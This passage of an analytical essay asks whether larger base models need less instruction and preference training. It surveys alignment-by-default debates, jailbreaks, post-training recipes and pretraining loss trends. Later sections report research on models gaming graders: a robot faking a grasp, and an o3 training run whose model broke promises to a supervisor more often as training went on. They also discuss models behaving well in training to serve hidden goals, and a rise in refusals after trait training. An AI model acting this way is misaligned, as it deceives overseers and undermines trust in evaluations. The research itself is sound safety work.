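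Feedback never measures exactly what people want, but a model that already has a concept of human values can score well by using it, even if the ratings are noisy. The ratings have to be good enough to lead training to that concept, but not so consistent that the model does better by predicting the raters' quirks. Wentworth gives this step a 10% to 20% chance of working, and the whole path about 10%.

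Scale could help a model learn what people want but make it less likely to act on that knowledge. A larger model may have a clearer concept of what people want, but it can also predict raters' mistakes more accurately. An experiment could test which of these the model uses by training models of several sizes on ratings with a known flaw, such as a bonus for flattery, and then asking people who don't share the flaw to judge the models' responses.

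Existing results are mixed. The larger reward models in *WorldPM* relied less on length and formatting, although raters often like both. This suggests that the models had learned a better standard than the raters' habits. But in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, student models tended to reproduce the mistakes of the weaker models that supervised them.

### Was understanding ever the hard part?

For years, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated the problem with stories about wishes that go wrong. In one, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The person hadn't specified that she should be unharmed, or anything else they took for granted.

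Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values, and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. The argument is about a task between understanding values and caring about them, which is producing an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is. An AI that merely understood values might not provide one, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally does what people mean instead of what they literally say. If a developer can get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's just by asking, then MIRI overestimated how hard it is to specify what people want.

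Because GPT-4 is post-trained, its answers can't show what pretraining alone provides. Researchers can easily test Barnett's central premise, though, by asking models of different sizes to rate unfamiliar outcomes and comparing the ratings with people's. A stricter test would search for the outcomes a model rates highest and check whether people like them too, because a rating function that works on typical cases can fail on outcomes chosen for their high ratings.

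Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because it gives developers more to get wrong when they try to instil those values, and progress on prediction helps only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

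Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a reason for treating the two so differently. He argued that an AI's error in reasoning about one subject tends to cause errors in others, whereas a wrong preference doesn't make it any worse at a subject like astrophysics. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that training can penalise bad conduct just as it penalises false statements, if the examples cover both. Bensinger replied that an AI with an unrelated goal could behave well in training because it expected this to serve that goal later, and it would then score as highly as an AI that shared our values.

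Another commenter argued that better understanding doesn't favour good goals over others. Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out "help people" among a small model's concepts and 18 bits to pick out "please the grader", but only 12 and 10 bits in a larger model. If each additional bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, then in both models training is four times as likely to settle on pleasing the grader as on helping people.

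No test of behaviour in training can rule out Bensinger's strategic AI, but one premise of the argument can be tested. Bensinger holds that an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. The persona account implies that traits are linked, so training a model on some should also give it others. Emergent misalignment suggests that this happens with bad traits. The shipping charter experiment is a rough first test of whether it happens with good ones, and GLM only partly followed the rules left out of its final training. Repeating the experiment with ordinary moral traits and models of several sizes would provide direct evidence on the dispute.

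The disagreement is also partly about what "human values" means. GPT-4 can report what people say they want, but some of its critics use the term to mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. No current dataset of ratings records those preferences.

### Evidence from newer assistants

Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that developers are basically succeeding in making models try to do what people intend. One piece of evidence is a test in which a model can trade on inside information. System prompts that strongly discouraged or encouraged this moved the rate of insider trading to nearly 0% or 100%. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to balance helpfulness against harmlessness and lacked only a clear statement of which mattered more. This shows that an assistant can act on a preference stated in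 its prompt, but not that it will act on unstated preferences, like those the genie's owner failed to spell out.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike of Anthropic on a separate reason for optimism, which is that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve. If developers can learn from failures, a model's values don't have to be right the first time. Yudkowsky and others doubt there will be enough time for this.

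Critics point to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) treats them as a sign that models haven't internalised the intended goal. In a related discussion, Andreoletti divides alignment by default into two predictions: that developers can easily train a character to have good values, and that they can easily make it dominate even when users try to bring out another. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first. Lu and colleagues found high success rates with role-playing prompts, which supports this reading, at least for open models of up to 70 billion parameters without reasoning training.

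Kovarik, another participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay, accepts that current models care about people's preferences, but says that the problem was always to make powerful models care robustly. Caring robustly includes having no competing aims, generalising correctly, and continuing to care when the model pursues its goals much harder and for longer. A language model that nobody could jailbreak, even without separate input or output filters, would give Kovarik reason for more optimism.

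## Do new models still need instruction and preference training?

Developers still train new models heavily after pretraining, and reinforcement learning has become the largest part of that work. They rely less on people to judge answers than they used to, and programs and other models now score many of them.

### How developers train models now

Lambert describes how developers have changed InstructGPT's three-step recipe of example responses, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In 2024, the developers of models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 added more steps, including reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In January 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of R1's training. It first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without example responses, and used the resulting model to give R1 its initial reasoning behaviour.

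The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the newest recipe with a model named MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. Instruction tuning gives a single model a foundation in reasoning and following requests.
2. Developers train copies of that model as specialists, each in one domain such as coding, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning.
3. One final model learns from all the specialists. It writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives each token.

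Lambert says that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use this method. Developers still use the older recipes to train the specialists, and Olmo 3's training also follows the older sequence.

Post-training took about a sixth of Olmo 3's training time, whereas SemiAnalysis estimates that it takes more than half of the compute at Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the difference probably comes from long tasks. Lambert shows Microsoft AI figures for a million task attempts during one day of training, in which the median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 for maths and science, and 93 for software engineering, which involved 249 turns. So a developer can use most of its compute for post-training but little of it to teach a model which answers people like.

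### Base models are still improving

Pretraining hasn't stalled either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published measurements of how well the company's base models predict text, and argues that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log P over a test text, where P is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better.

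Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Their figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The faster rate means that the typical probability of the correct token rises by 17% a year (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17), up from 2%.

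Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If that is right, OpenAI's assistants became much more capable while their base models hardly improved at prediction.

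The measurements may hide some improvement, though. OpenAI changed its method of splitting text into tokens during this period, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI had little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

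The test text was code, so even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether base models know more about what people want. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. On that view, a better base model has more knowledge for post-training to make accessible, but it still needs post-training.

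### A bigger model that people liked a little more

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, looks like a natural test of the hypothesis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 56.8% to 63.2% of queries, depending on the query type. That is a lead of 0.27 to 0.54 on the Bradley-Terry scale, less than a third of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. However, GPT-4o was already a polished assistant, which left less room for improvement.

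Factual knowledge improved more clearly. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of difficult short questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. This fits the finding by Mitchell and colleagues that larger-scale pretraining mostly adds facts.

The preference results can't show what pretraining contributed, because GPT-4.5 also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used new techniques to train it on data derived from smaller models, and credits them with making its conversation more natural and improving its grasp of nuance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they are having a hard time after failing a test. The older model gives a numbered list of advice, while GPT-4.5 offers a few words of sympathy and asks whether the user wants to talk or would prefer a distraction. Either pretraining or the later training could have produced that difference.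 OpenAI also wrote that teaching models about human needs becomes more important as they grow, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models learned preferences without explicit feedback.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to GPT-4.5, attributed more of the improvement to pretraining. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as seeing a gain in capability that "comes 'for free' from just pretraining a bigger model". But this was his impression of the finished product, which had also been through post-training. A proper test would give the base versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 identical post-training and ask people to compare the results.

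### Which jobs could scale take over?

Feedback does several jobs, and scale is better suited to some of them than to others.

A model probably needs the least feedback to learn the format and default character of its answers. Size alone isn't enough, since the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base often failed to answer bare questions. But a large base model needs only a little instruction data, such as LIMA's thousand examples or some mixed into the pretraining data. Rankings of answers may be unnecessary for this, although they can still improve the result.

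A larger base model may predict people's reactions to a reply more accurately, but when those reactions conflict, a developer still has to decide which reply the assistant should give. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, includes a conversation with a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. The user doesn't want to see a doctor and just asks for calming films. One model recommends films. Another warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, and then recommends films. Some people would be grateful for the warning, and others would find it patronising.

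Pretraining can't teach a model a preference that doesn't appear in its training text, such as a company wanting double quotation marks in its code or a reader liking poems that mention the sun. But one sentence in the prompt may be enough to tell the model, without any feedback on its answers. A larger model should make better use of that sentence.

Long tasks are harder because small failures add up. If a model acts acceptably on 99% of turns, and each turn is independent, it has only an 8% chance of getting through 249 turns without a lapse. At 99.9% per turn, the chance is 78%. Better pretraining can reduce the rate of mistakes, but a model trained to predict text also tends to continue existing patterns, such as following buggy code with more buggy code. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks can reward a model for noticing and correcting its mistakes. Ordinary text has few examples of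 this over hundreds of tool calls, so scale is unlikely to replace this training soon.

Feedback can also teach skills that go beyond those in human text, or that text demonstrates too rarely. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", as Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) reports. The company's own results show why:

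| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance coding tasks (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

OpenAI had trained o3-mini to reason before answering. It was far ahead in maths, where a program can check the answer, but well behind on freelance coding tasks. Newer models combine both approaches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and says the model has helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. These skills need feedback, but a proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

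### Fewer human labels, more feedback

A model can need a great deal of feedback but very few human judgements of its answers. Human labels are the most expensive kind of feedback, because someone has to read every answer, and also the kind that better base models can most easily replace. The clearest example is the Claude assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels, though its training still included 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

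AI feedback tends to replace human labels. Lambert says that modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models to grade work that a program can't check. A better base model should make a better judge, so here scale reduces the need for human labels and makes more preference training possible. But the judge may have learned its standards from earlier human labels, so people's judgements can still influence a model that no one has rated directly.

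Written principles take comparatively little work, since a page of rules can cover millions of answers. They suit contested choices, where someone has to make a decision, and unusual tastes, where the model needs to be told something about a person. A larger model may need less explanation of what "be fair" means, but people still have to choose the principle.

Checkable rewards require a task and a test, but not a judgment about each answer. They can scale with the supply of tasks and compute, but they reward any answer that passes the test. For example, a program that checks whether code works can't detect whether the model that wrote it lied to a supervisor while doing so.

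### Learning to please the grader

All four kinds of feedback require resources. Lambert warns that the most advanced post-training is becoming too expensive for most researchers. The company doing the post-training may also have to monitor the model while it works. OpenAI said that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as running those models.

A less visible drawback is that a model may learn to score well with the grader (the program or model that scores its work) instead of satisfying the people it stands in for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an example that predates chatbots, in which people were training a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like it was grasping it.

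Language models can do something similar with more understanding of the situation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a more systematic test. A model that serves people and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature of code, such as double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leaders prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two. Both copies then write code, and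 the measure is

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it − rate when the leaders want it

If 70% of the first copy's programs have the feature and 40% of the second's do, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The models also learn what users prefer, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it. Putting the information in a prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

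*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during the run. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leaders instead, the gap changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

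The same method worked on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two sets of beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. With documents in which the grader valued honesty, the later model was more honest than the earlier one, so someone who tested only that condition would have concluded that further training had improved the model's character.

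These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the run left out safety training. Later versions may also have learned the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations, and none adequately accounted for the trend. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, raising its average grader gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap rose much less for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, from 2 to 15 points.

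Scaling up models could make this problem worse. The researchers expect models that know more about their own situation to find the strategy more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models get some of this knowledge from pretraining, so a larger base model may understand both people and graders better.

### Rewarding good traits

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's character. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in fields such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the normal mix alone.

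The model with the extra conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant on 30 of the evaluations where it did better and on three where it did worse. It also did at least as well as the model without them on tests of science, maths, coding and instruction following.

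In another version, all the added conversations were about health. That model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a shorter account, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) say this transfer initially surprised them. The transfer supports the persona account's prediction that good traits are linked. It is stronger evidence than the shipping charter experiment because it involves ordinary moral traits.

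The improvements depended on the criteria used for reward. Seven of the ten evaluations the researchers checked improved significantly with the trait criteria, but none did when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. So training for general helpfulness wasn't enough for this model, even though it must already have known a good deal about honesty and fairness. The experiment used one type of starting model, so it can't show whether a larger one would need less specific criteria.

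The training also made good behaviour harder to undo. A prompt to play a bad medical adviser lowered the trait-trained model's average score on health evaluations by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the other model. The trait-trained model was also less affected by later training on harmful medical advice than a model that had no reinforcement learning, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

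Ordinary users also faced more refusals, which rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. On the safety evaluations, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But the extra refusals don't explain all the gains. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

A model that had learned to please graders could also show many of these improvements, because it would try to do well on any safety test it recognised. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The contrastive method would test this more directly. If the trait-trained model still kept its promises after documents taught it that the grader rewarded breaking them, its honesty would depend less on the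 reward it expected.
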